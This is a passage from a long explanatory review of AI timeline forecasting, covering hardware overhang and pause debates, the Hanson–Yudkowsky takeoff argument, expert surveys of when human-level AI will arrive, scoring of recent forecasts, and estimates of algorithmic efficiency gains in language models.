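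Countries could try to avoid the race by treaty. Shulman and Armstrong thought countries had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but that a treaty would be harder to enforce. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large specialised equipment, while AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor scientists and machines throughout each country. A country that cheated might also become too powerful to punish. This pessimism makes sense if software is the bottleneck and sufficient hardware is everywhere, but if the first human-level AI needs an enormous data centre, inspectors could look for that.

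### What to speed up and what to slow down

If sudden change is the danger, one response is to change the order in which technologies arrive. *Why early singularities are softer* considers several ways to do this, and Sandberg finds problems with all of them.

Sandberg suggested that if AI remained disappointing but still made an occasional significant advance, people should prepare institutions for a late breakthrough, and perhaps even deliberately slow Moore's law. Slowing it could greatly reduce the excess computing power available when the breakthrough came. Suppose sufficient hardware exists in 2030 and the software arrives in 2060. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the first developers will have about a million times the power they need. If it doubles every three years, they will have about a thousand times. But Sandberg asked who would want to slow Moore's law, given how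 much everyone gains from better computers. Few people pay to maintain protections against something that seems unlikely, and a breakthrough after decades of failure would surprise almost everyone.

A LessWrong reader who commented on the Muehlhauser draft raised another problem with giving up dangerous technologies. A country that does so alone hands the lead to others, and a global agreement might not be feasible until sophisticated AI is already close. The same reader hoped that market forces would help, since non-military customers would not buy unsafe machines. Market forces would help only if a failure harmed the buyer and happened early enough to affect the next sale.

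The second option was to remove the limits on software right away, so that AI would arrive while hardware was still scarce. Sandberg presumed this would be very hard, because if it were easy somebody would already have done it. Unlike the first option, it would also reduce the time to prepare. Bringing human-level AI forward from 2060 to 2030 would make the transition afterwards slower but leave thirty fewer years to prepare for it. Whether that is better depends on when researchers learn the most. Someone who agrees with Hanson that abstract work is nearly useless should prefer years spent with real but limited AI, while someone who thinks the first human-level AI will already be dangerous should prefer the extra thirty years of preparation.

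Sandberg's third option was to pursue whole brain emulation first. He thought its arrival depended more on hardware, and that people could speed it up by working on scanning and the relevant neuroscience. He also thought an emulation was more likely to be docile than an artificial design. But a delay in the neuroscience would bring back the overhang.

Emulation research could also teach developers how to build other kinds of AI. Sandberg thought this would be relatively good, because that AI would come early and have little spare hardware. Bostrom worried about it more than Sandberg did. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he feared that developers could use partial knowledge of the brain to build AI that borrowed some of its mechanisms but lacked human motives, before anyone understood that AI well. Sandberg was trying to avoid a sudden transition, while Bostrom was also comparing how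 safe the different kinds of AI would be.

### A few insights or many small tools

All these plans depend on whether a single project could suddenly get far ahead. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on a shared blog in late 2008, and their posts make up much of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind within weeks or even hours.

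Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose founders tell investors that their tools are so good at improving one another that the firm will soon outgrow the rest of the economy. He then gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse in the 1960s. Engelbart hoped that better computer tools would help his team build still better ones. He was right about how important such tools would become, but his team did not advance much faster than the rest of the world. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had not changed the most important part of the process, the brains of the people using them, whereas an AI that rewrote its own program would improve the intelligence making the improvements.

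Yudkowsky also argued from human evolution that a small change in brain design can have enormous effects. Chimpanzee brains are built on much the same plan as human ones, yet only humans have built cities and reached the Moon. In his conversation with AI Impacts, Hanson said he thought that several modest improvements, rather than a major difference in brain architecture, had given humans language, which let them accumulate culture. He said that evidence of a major architectural difference would change his view of intelligence.

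Hanson thinks intelligence consists mostly of many tools, each useful for a limited range of tasks. A project with one brilliant idea would still need thousands of others, and would get most of them from the rest of the world. His evidence comes from other kinds of innovation. The best locomotives improved in fairly small steps from about 1800, and in every academic field the most cited papers receive only a small share of all citations. An economist writing for Econlib (2013) sided with Hanson, expecting that if superintelligence emerged, it would do so gradually and without giving whoever was first a dramatic advantage.

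This evidence is relevant but indirect. Citations measure how much attention a paper gets, and a paper with a modest share of citations could still supply the last piece needed for a working system. Steady technical improvement can also have sudden economic effects. A machine that gets 10% cheaper every year replaces no workers until it costs less than they do, and then it may replace many.

The dispute affects the date as well as the speed. Hanson called progress "lumpy" if it depends on a few large advances. He accepted that if human-level AI needs only one advance and takes 200 years on average, it has a one in 200 chance of arriving each year, and people ought to prepare immediately. If it needs many small advances, the delays largely average out and an early surprise is very unlikely. The table shows the chance of arrival within thirty years if the average wait is still 200 years but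 researchers must complete several equally difficult steps in order.

| Steps needed | Chance of arrival within 30 years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 3.7% |
| 5 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.0004% |

This is a strong argument against preparing early just in case, but only if the average wait is known. Suppose a forecaster accepts ten steps but gives a 10% chance that the average wait is 40 years instead of 200. In the faster case, AI would have a 22% chance of arriving within thirty years, which adds 2.2 percentage points to the overall probability. That is more than 5,000 times the last figure in the table. For someone who believes in many small steps, nearly all the risk of early AI comes from the chance that the steps take less time than expected.

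Since 2008, Hanson has looked more right about the pattern of AI progress, and Yudkowsky about its importance. IAPS describes the trend in AI as fairly steady, and many companies have reached similar abilities within months of one another. But steady progress can be fast, and forecasts of a century or more now look much too long. Neither man's evidence shows what will happen once AI can do most AI research itself, a question Yudkowsky tried to analyse in economic terms in 2013.

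### Would a pause store up a jump?

*Superintelligence* brought the overhang argument to a much larger audience. Bostrom described the speed of a takeoff as the effort put into improving a system divided by the system's "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. An overhang lowers recalcitrance just after the breakthrough, because adding spare computers is easy.

Bostrom also considered a case in which a system's intelligence doubles every 18 months under constant effort, which requires recalcitrance to halve with each doubling. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that this doesn't match the past, according to *Summary*, a forum post that condenses one of his papers. Computers have improved exponentially for fifty years, but each doubling has added less intelligence than the last, which suggests that recalcitrance has been rising. This is a serious objection to the idea that spare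 hardware would make one AI enormously cleverer. It is a weaker objection to the idea that spare hardware would run many copies, since a thousand copies can do a thousand times as much routine work even if none gets cleverer.

Once AI companies were training large models, people began to use the argument about unused computing power to oppose slowing down. In early 2023 *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said that a shorter timeline would probably mean a slower takeoff, partly because less unused computing power would have built up. A month later an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Critics replied that chips would keep improving during a pause and that developers would jump ahead when it ended.

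The size of the jump depends on the length of the pause and on what continues in the meantime. If available computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate that You found for new AI chips, it would grow only 1.6-fold during a six-month pause, but 16-fold over three years and about 9,500-fold over ten. Software research matters even more. If it also continued to improve efficiency 3.5-fold a year, developers would have about 670 times as much effective compute after a three-year pause. That estimate is probably too high, because the pause would forbid the large experiments that researchers need to test many of their ideas.

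Even so, a pause, like late software, doesn't make AI more powerful at any date than it would otherwise have been. It only removes the intermediate systems, which people might have learned from, and in return researchers get three more years to study the systems they already have. The critics' argument therefore depends on the claim that experience with slightly better models is worth more than the extra time, which is much less obvious than the overhang arithmetic.

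A long and credible pause would also reduce orders for AI chips, but would not end them, because existing models would still have paying users. Governments could limit chip production too, but this again raises Sandberg's question about who would agree to it.

Governments could instead prevent the jump by lifting the limit gradually. Suppose that hardware grew 16-fold during a three-year pause, and that the permitted size of a training run then rose 2.5-fold every six months. The limit would catch up with the hardware after another three years, and developers would pass through the intermediate sizes on the way. This plan requires inspectors who can measure large training runs and governments that keep cooperating after the pause, when each has more to gain by breaking the agreement. If the agreement collapsed, whoever moved first could use the stored computing power, which is the kind of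 race Shulman and Armstrong feared.

Racing ahead may not avoid a jump because, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, the first powerful AI could create an overhang by finding better algorithms. Calls for a pause have continued, including one in 2026 from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The overhang argument is more persuasive against a pause that covers only some developers, because the others would keep their chips and experience.

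## What experts said when asked for dates

Ord's plan for safety research depended on a guess that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. A simple way to get such a guess is to ask people who work on AI. In 1972, Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, polled 67 British and American computer scientists on how long it would take computers to reach the intelligence of an adult human. Müller and Bostrom (2016) give the answers from his graph in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. About 70% said fifty years or more, and over a quarter said twenty years, which was much too soon.

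In 2006 the organisers of a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop asked when machines would first be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 voters, 41% chose "more than fifty years" and another 41% chose "never".

### Polls of people interested in general AI

The polls that followed reached small groups who already took human-level AI seriously. In *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) surveyed people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. There were 21 participants, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. Their median date for AI that passes the Turing test was 2040, with a 10% chance by 2020 and 90% by 2075. They expected AI to produce research worthy of a Nobel Prize only five years later, in 2045.

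The experts were also asked to imagine that the field received $100 billion, although a typo made this $1 billion on some forms. Their dates changed by only a few years. That fits Shulman and Sandberg's view that AI research consists largely of steps that money can't shorten, but the experts may also have stayed close to the dates they had already written down.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, collected 35 forms at a conference held by the Future of Humanity Institute. They defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median date by which participants gave such a machine a 50% chance of existing was 2050, but individual answers ran from 2030 to 3050. Participants also disagreed about where the software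 would come from. Of 32 people, eight expected the first such machine to be very close to a biological brain, twelve expected it to be inspired by the brain, and twelve expected it to be completely artificial. Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results "with a large grain of salt" because the participants were self-selected.

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. Their target, a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, was easier to reach.

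| Group | Replies | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
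| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The often-quoted overall median of 2040 is also the median of the most optimistic group, which supplied 42% of the replies. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that only the 29 most-cited authors were leading experts, and that researchers who specialise in general AI might be predisposed to expect it early. Using only the most-cited authors' replies moves the median ten years later, to 2050, which is a small change compared with the 46 years between those authors' 10% and 90% dates.

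The groups differed more over what would happen next. The general-AI researchers gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within thirty years of reaching the first target, while the most-cited authors gave 50%.

### Surveys of machine-learning researchers

Since 2016 AI Impacts has surveyed a much broader group, researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) compares the first three rounds, which had 352, 738 and 2,778 respondents. The surveys asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition excludes only tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. This is a harder target than Müller and Bostrom's, which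 covered most professions instead of every task and did not require machines to be cheaper than people.

Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50% at 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The last two surveys were little more than a year apart, and OpenAI released ChatGPT between them. AI Impacts also expanded its invitations from two publication venues to six, but this doesn't explain the thirteen-year change, since authors from the original two venues gave answers very similar to everyone else's.

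*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of researchers whose median forecast was 2060 for machines that can collectively do almost all economically relevant work. Some of them had also given forecasts in 2016, and their combined forecast had moved fourteen years later, from 2062 to 2076, despite rapid advances in deep learning between the two surveys.

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly questions a panel of 339 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The institute also questions members of the public and superforecasters, who have been unusually accurate in past forecasting tournaments. Roughly half the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

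The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's April and May 2026 forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Artificial general intelligence was defined as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, while costing up to five times as much as the human labour it replaces.

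Those dates apply only if such AI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying the probabilities for each date by 80% gives about a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median is closer to 2057. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of two questions. The institute also asked when most panelists would *agree* that the AI exists, which could be years after it does.

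### Hanson's question about the past

Robin Hanson took a different approach. He asked AI specialists he met, typically people with about twenty years' experience, how far their own subfield had come in that time as a fraction of the distance to human-level ability. They usually answered 5 to 10%, and most had seen no acceleration. If *f* is the fraction covered in twenty years and the pace stays constant, then

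years left = 20 × (1 − *f*) / *f*

This gives 180 years for an answer of 10% and 380 years for 5%. Hanson asked about the past because specialists have seen it for themselves, whereas predicting when human-level AI will arrive requires them to guess about fields they don't know.

Much of the delay comes from assuming constant speed. Suppose a subfield covered 5% of the distance in the last twenty years and its pace now doubles every twenty years. It covers another 10%, 20% and 40% in the next three periods and finishes about 66 years from now, instead of the 380 years it would take at constant speed. Researchers in the AI Impacts surveys were much more likely to report acceleration than a slowdown. In 2023, 60% said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there, and 17% said the first half.

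AI Impacts also asked researchers how much of the distance to human level their area had covered since they joined it. Extrapolating the median answer in a straight line, as Hanson does, puts human-level performance only 19 years away, so the method doesn't produce late dates by itself. The median respondent had worked in their area for five years, mostly in the era of deep learning, while Hanson's specialists were largely describing the 1990s and 2000s. Their descriptions of those decades may have been accurate, but they predicted progress in the next decade poorly.

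Neither group had a way to measure how much work remained. A researcher who says computer vision has come 10% of the way is estimating the size of problems nobody has solved, which might need one new idea or many.

### How much credit experts give to software

Most surveys ask for a date but not how much of the wait is for software. In the January 2024 version of the AI Impacts paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), respondents answered a more direct question: for each of five inputs, how much slower would AI have advanced over the previous decade with only half as much of it? The inputs were researcher effort, the fall in the cost of computation, work on training data, funding, and progress in algorithms.

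The experts thought AI progress would have slowed the most if computing costs had fallen half as much, and the least if researcher effort or algorithmic progress had been halved. But the differences were fairly small, and Grace and colleagues read the answers as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the main cause of progress.

In the trade-off picture, software efficiency and physical compute multiply, so halving the growth of one slows progress by half of that input's share. If the two contributed equally, halving the growth of either would slow progress by a quarter. Fairly even answers therefore imply that experts attribute a substantial share of progress to software, though less than to hardware.

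The inputs overlap, however, so the answers can't be added up. Researchers' effort produces better algorithms, and cheap computation lets researchers test more of them. "Half" is also ambiguous. Suppose a calculation that cost $100 at the start of the decade costs $1 at the end. If the price had fallen by half as many dollars, it would have ended at about $50, and researchers could afford only twice as much computation as at the start. If it had fallen by half as many orders of magnitude, it would have ended at $10, and they could afford ten times as much. Many people answered that progress would have been unaffected or would have stopped entirely, which suggested to Grace and colleagues that some had misunderstood the question.

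The question also covers a decade in which researchers already had a method that worked, so Müller and Bostrom's survey is better evidence of what experts thought before that was clear. Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence and let people choose several. Methods that were completely unknown at the time were chosen by 32.5%, compared with 37.3% for faster hardware and 39.6% for neural networks. Among the general-AI researchers, 46% chose whole brain emulation, while none of the most-cited authors did.

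### What the wording changes

Small differences in how a question is asked can change the answer by decades. In 2023 AI Impacts asked half its respondents to name years for fixed probabilities and the other half to name probabilities for fixed years. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away.

AI Impacts asked some respondents about occupations instead of tasks. They gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people by 2116, 69 years after the 2047 date for every *task*. An occupation consists of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. The people asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought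 machines would take over last, so they may have had harder cases in mind. They also weren't told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The gap is far larger than the shift between 2022 and 2023 that drew so much attention, so quoting 2047 without 2116 leaves out a very different answer to nearly the same question.

A reader commenting on titotal's forum post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* made a similar complaint, that the baseline scenario in one LEAP question seemed to describe faster progress than several other forecasts did. This makes it hard to tell what panelists would have said without that scenario.

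The statistical method matters less. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting a curve to each person's answers and combining the curves both require judgement. For the 2016 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* gives a median of 2058, while Grace and colleagues give 2061. Using the mean instead of the median makes a bigger difference. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, it moves the 50% date from 2040 to 2081, because respondents can't choose a year in the past but can choose one as distant as 5000, which raises the mean.

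The results could also be biased because only 15% of those invited took the 2023 survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that AI Impacts paid participants so that it would not hear only from enthusiasts. Researchers who did their undergraduate studies in Asia were less likely to reply and expected high-level machine intelligence earlier, so a more representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

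Surveying a different population has a much greater effect. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Anthropic's staff see new models earlier than most people, but they also chose to work at a company that expects rapid progress.

### Always twenty-five years away?

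In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. More than a third gave dates 15 to 25 years away. Experts and non-experts made similar predictions, and those current in 2012 were much like the ones that had already failed. If people say "in about twenty years" in every decade, their answers contain little information about AI. The later surveys only partly fit this pattern.

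| Survey | Median year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | 2040 | 31 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 2050 | 39 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 2040 | 27 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| LEAP, 2026 (if before 2100) | 2050 | 24 |

The surveys' definitions differ, so the AI Impacts rows give the best comparison. In those surveys, the expected wait fell by 21 years between 2016 and 2023. Respondents were clearly reacting to events, although LEAP's experts, surveyed three years later, gave the same wait as the 2023 respondents.

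### Scoring recent forecasts

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2050, but the same groups have also made short-range forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared many of these with actual progress over the previous 18 months. He joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and predicted faster progress than most.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
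|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
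| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that what they predicted for the next six months usually took six to eighteen months.

Mathematics produced the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) considered a slightly easier target, AI solving a Millennium problem or substantially helping to solve one, and gave it a 10% chance by 2027 and 60% by 2040. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026. A single event can't show that a 10% forecast was wrong,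 since one in ten events given that chance should happen. But nearly all the errors in the table go in the same direction, which is hard to explain by bad luck.

Todd attributes his errors to two causes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread benchmark scores, which tend to rise along a curve. A rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so a low score can be much closer to a high one than it looks.

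These results are a good reason to expect human-level AI earlier than the survey medians, but they don't show how much earlier. Most of the misses concern mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check an answer, and the definitions above also include work that is much harder to grade. Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Researchers also haven't always underestimated the pace of progress. Respondents in the later surveys gave later dates for 15 of 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016, even though their date for high-level machine intelligence had moved earlier.

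Some forecasters had begun to adjust their forecasts by spring 2026. LEAP's superforecasters gave a median date of 2028 for when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, two years earlier than the experts' median. All three groups expected AI to manage tasks of three to four hours by the end of the year, and before the survey closed, a new Anthropic model passed the three-hour mark.

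## How fast AI software has improved

Early forecasters had no measure of software to set beside the hardware trend. Researchers have since settled on a workable one: they fix a level of ability and track how much computation developers need to reach it. They often report how long the requirement takes to halve, which converts to a yearly gain:

yearly gain = 2^(12 / halving time in months)

A halving time of twelve months means efficiency doubles each year, and one of eight months means it nearly triples. Published estimates for language models range from less than 2-fold a year to about 60-fold, partly because researchers are measuring different things.

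### Reaching the same result with less computation

Chess offers an early example. Moravec estimated that Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, was equivalent to a computer running 1 to 3 × 10^12 instructions a second. In 2003 Kasparov drew a match with the program Deep Junior, which ran on a computer that managed about 1.5 × 10^10. If Deep Blue's figure was 1.5 × 10^12, the computation needed to play Kasparov on even terms fell a hundredfold in six years, or about 2.2-fold a year. Two short matches are a rough measure of strength. This is also the computation needed to play, whereas most later studies count the computation needed to train.

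*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that Stockfish 8, a much later program than Deep Blue, would have played at Kasparov's level on a desktop processor from 1994. That was three years before Deep Blue beat him on an IBM supercomputer. So chess had a hardware overhang, meaning that home computers were already fast enough to play at that level but the software wasn't yet good enough.

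Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, looked for the same pattern in logic problems, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, scheduling and similar optimisation problems, and machine learning. Better software contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much to progress as better hardware. Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, and Go programs gained about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year for three. Hardware seemed to explain around half the gain in both games. The rate of improvement varied widely in other fields. Some optimisation programs doubled in speed every year, while programs for a class of logic puzzles improved by only 5 to 15% a year in competitions.

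Grace warned that such figures are probably too high for software in general. People tend to write about the problems that improved most, and programmers make the fastest progress on what they can measure. The logic puzzles show the bias from choosing which problems to write about, because surveys that picked their problems afterwards found much faster progress than the competitions did.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that compared hardware and software without the usual guesswork about what each contributed. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran logic-puzzle programs from 2019 on computers from 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems, so about twenty years of better software had helped as much as twenty years of better hardware.

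Hernandez and Brown (2020), in OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency*, applied the method to training neural networks. They looked for later networks that matched the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, with less training compute. They measured compute in teraflop/s-days, where one teraflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine running at 10^12 FLOP/s performs in a day.

| Network | Date | Training computation (teraflop/s-days) | Gain since AlexNet |
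|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 3.1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 0.71 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 0.28 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 0.15 | 21 |
| EfficientNet | May 2019 | 0.069 | 44 |

A 44-fold gain in seven years is about 1.7-fold a year. Hardware that doubled in power every two years would have gained 11-fold over the same period.

Hernandez and Brown found much faster gains over shorter periods. The Transformer beat an older translation system with 61 times less training computation three years later, and AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero with eight times less after one year. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 needed five times less after three months, a rate that would compound to 625-fold over a year. Such a rate isn't expected to last, because the first team to reach a goal often wastes computation, and later teams can remove the obvious waste only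 once.

The method also measures progress only after someone has first achieved a capability. Hernandez and Brown thought that creating a new capability usually represents more conceptual progress than later reductions in the compute it requires. A forecaster who agrees with Chalmers that the right algorithms are still missing will therefore learn little from the efficiency gains since AlexNet about when someone will find them.

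### Fitting a model to hundreds of systems

Few networks reach exactly the same score, so researchers often fit a statistical model to all of them. Suppose a developer trains two networks with the same methods, and the second uses ten times as much computation and scores 60 instead of 50. A year later, a third network scores 55 with the same computation as the first. Better software added 5 points, half the gain from the tenfold increase in computation, so it was equivalent to multiplying computation by 10^0.5, or about 3.2. With hundreds of networks, researchers estimate the effects of computation and date together.

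Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, scored on how well they predicted the next word of a text. In their model, better methods make a network behave as if it were larger and had trained on more data. They estimated that the computation needed for a given score had halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain a year that people usually round to 3. The 95% confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives almost the same range, 2- to 6-fold a year, citing a 2024 study.

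Even for a single task, the estimated rate of progress depends on the method. Hernandez and Brown's figures imply that the computation needed for image classification halved about every fifteen months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a statistical estimate by Erdil and Besiroglu that it halved every nine months for the same set of images, with an interval of 4 to 25 months.

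The rate for language models implies a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Physical computation in training runs grew roughly a millionfold, so software accounted for a little over four of the ten orders of magnitude by which effective compute grew. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attributed a 7-fold gain to the Transformer alone, equal to nearly two years of progress. The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation, and they did not observe a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data because nobody in 2014 had trained a language model large enough for the comparison.

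### Higher estimates since 2025

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured a wider range of abilities. Most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so they combined 38 of them into one scale. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. The original GPT-4 rates 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 rates 2.65. They then assumed that

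capability = *k* × ln(training computation) + software quality

To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since each generation used one set of methods. The average *k* was 0.168. Software quality among the leading models rose by 0.297 a year. Developers would have needed e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, times as much computation each year to get the same improvement without better software. The capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 a year, so software accounted for roughly half of the increase.

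In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) took a dozen levels on a combined benchmark index. For each level, Scher found the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training computation than any earlier model, and fitted a line to them. The computation needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and almost 60-fold a year in an average that gave more weight to levels with better data.

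The table also includes the estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Epoch AI lists this estimate as 3-fold. Pre-training is the main stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (revised) |
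| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, statistical fit | Mostly pre-training | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct comparison | Mostly pre-training | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Scher, 2025, overall view | Catching up with earlier models | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Ho for Epoch AI, 2026, best guess | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

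The last row comes from *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review that Anson Ho, who was first author on both earlier papers, wrote for Epoch AI in February 2026. He puts an 80% chance on the true rate falling within his range, but calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his guess could change from day to day. Over three years, the low end of his range, 2-fold a year, compounds to an 8-fold gain, and the high end, 50-fold a year, compounds to 125,000-fold.

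### Why the estimates disagree

Developers of leading models rarely publish how much computation they used, so estimates of software progress can depend heavily on a few models. The 2025 paper by Ho, Denain and colleagues uses *k* to measure how much capability extra computation adds. Using only Llama 2 models gives *k* = 0.20 and a software gain of 4-fold a year, while using only Llama 3.1 models gives *k* = 0.12 and a gain of 20-fold a year. Each value of *k* is based on four models. A lower *k* implies faster software progress because better software has to explain more of the improvement in capability.

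Direct comparisons can produce even larger errors. GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used a fifth as much training computation. An estimate based only on those two models would imply that software efficiency improves fivefold each month, or 5^12 (over 200 million) times a year. More plausibly, xAI used a great deal of computation to make up for weaker software.

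A critic who commented on Scher's post suspected that two such models, Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, accounted for most of the result. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. The two disagreed less than it had seemed. Scher predicted that the computation needed to match a particular DeepSeek model would fall 20-fold in a year, and the critic predicted about 13-fold.

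The statistical method has a different weakness. It assumes that every laboratory has equally good software in a given year, which is false. If the laboratories with the most computation also have the best software, the method will attribute some of the software's effect to computation and so underestimate software progress. If smaller laboratories have better software because they have to economise, it will overestimate progress. Whitfill has argued that this could matter a great deal. According to Ho's review for Epoch AI, software progress could be up to nine times slower than the 2024 paper estimated. Taken literally, that would mean a halving every six years instead of every eight months.

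Much of the gap between 3-fold and 20-fold arises because the researchers set out to measure different things. Scher distinguishes catching up, which is how quickly the computation needed for an existing ability falls, from progress at the frontier, which is how much software improvements help the leading developers reach abilities that no model has had. Forecasts of human-level AI depend mainly on progress at the frontier. This is harder to measure because it requires comparing today's methods with what the old methods would have achieved with today's computation, and nobody has made that comparison.

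Catching up is probably faster than advancing the frontier. Followers know that the goal is achievable, and they often learn something about how the leader reached it. They can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of BERT's training computation. That 33-fold gain in efficiency excludes the computation used to train BERT itself. Distillation requires a more capable model to already exist, so it reduces the computation needed to reproduce old abilities but does little to advance the frontier.

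Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore left distilled models out of their main estimate. Scher included them, which is reasonable for estimating how fast followers catch up, since followers will use whatever models exist. Nobody can cleanly separate distilled models from the rest, because developers often don't disclose where their training data came from.

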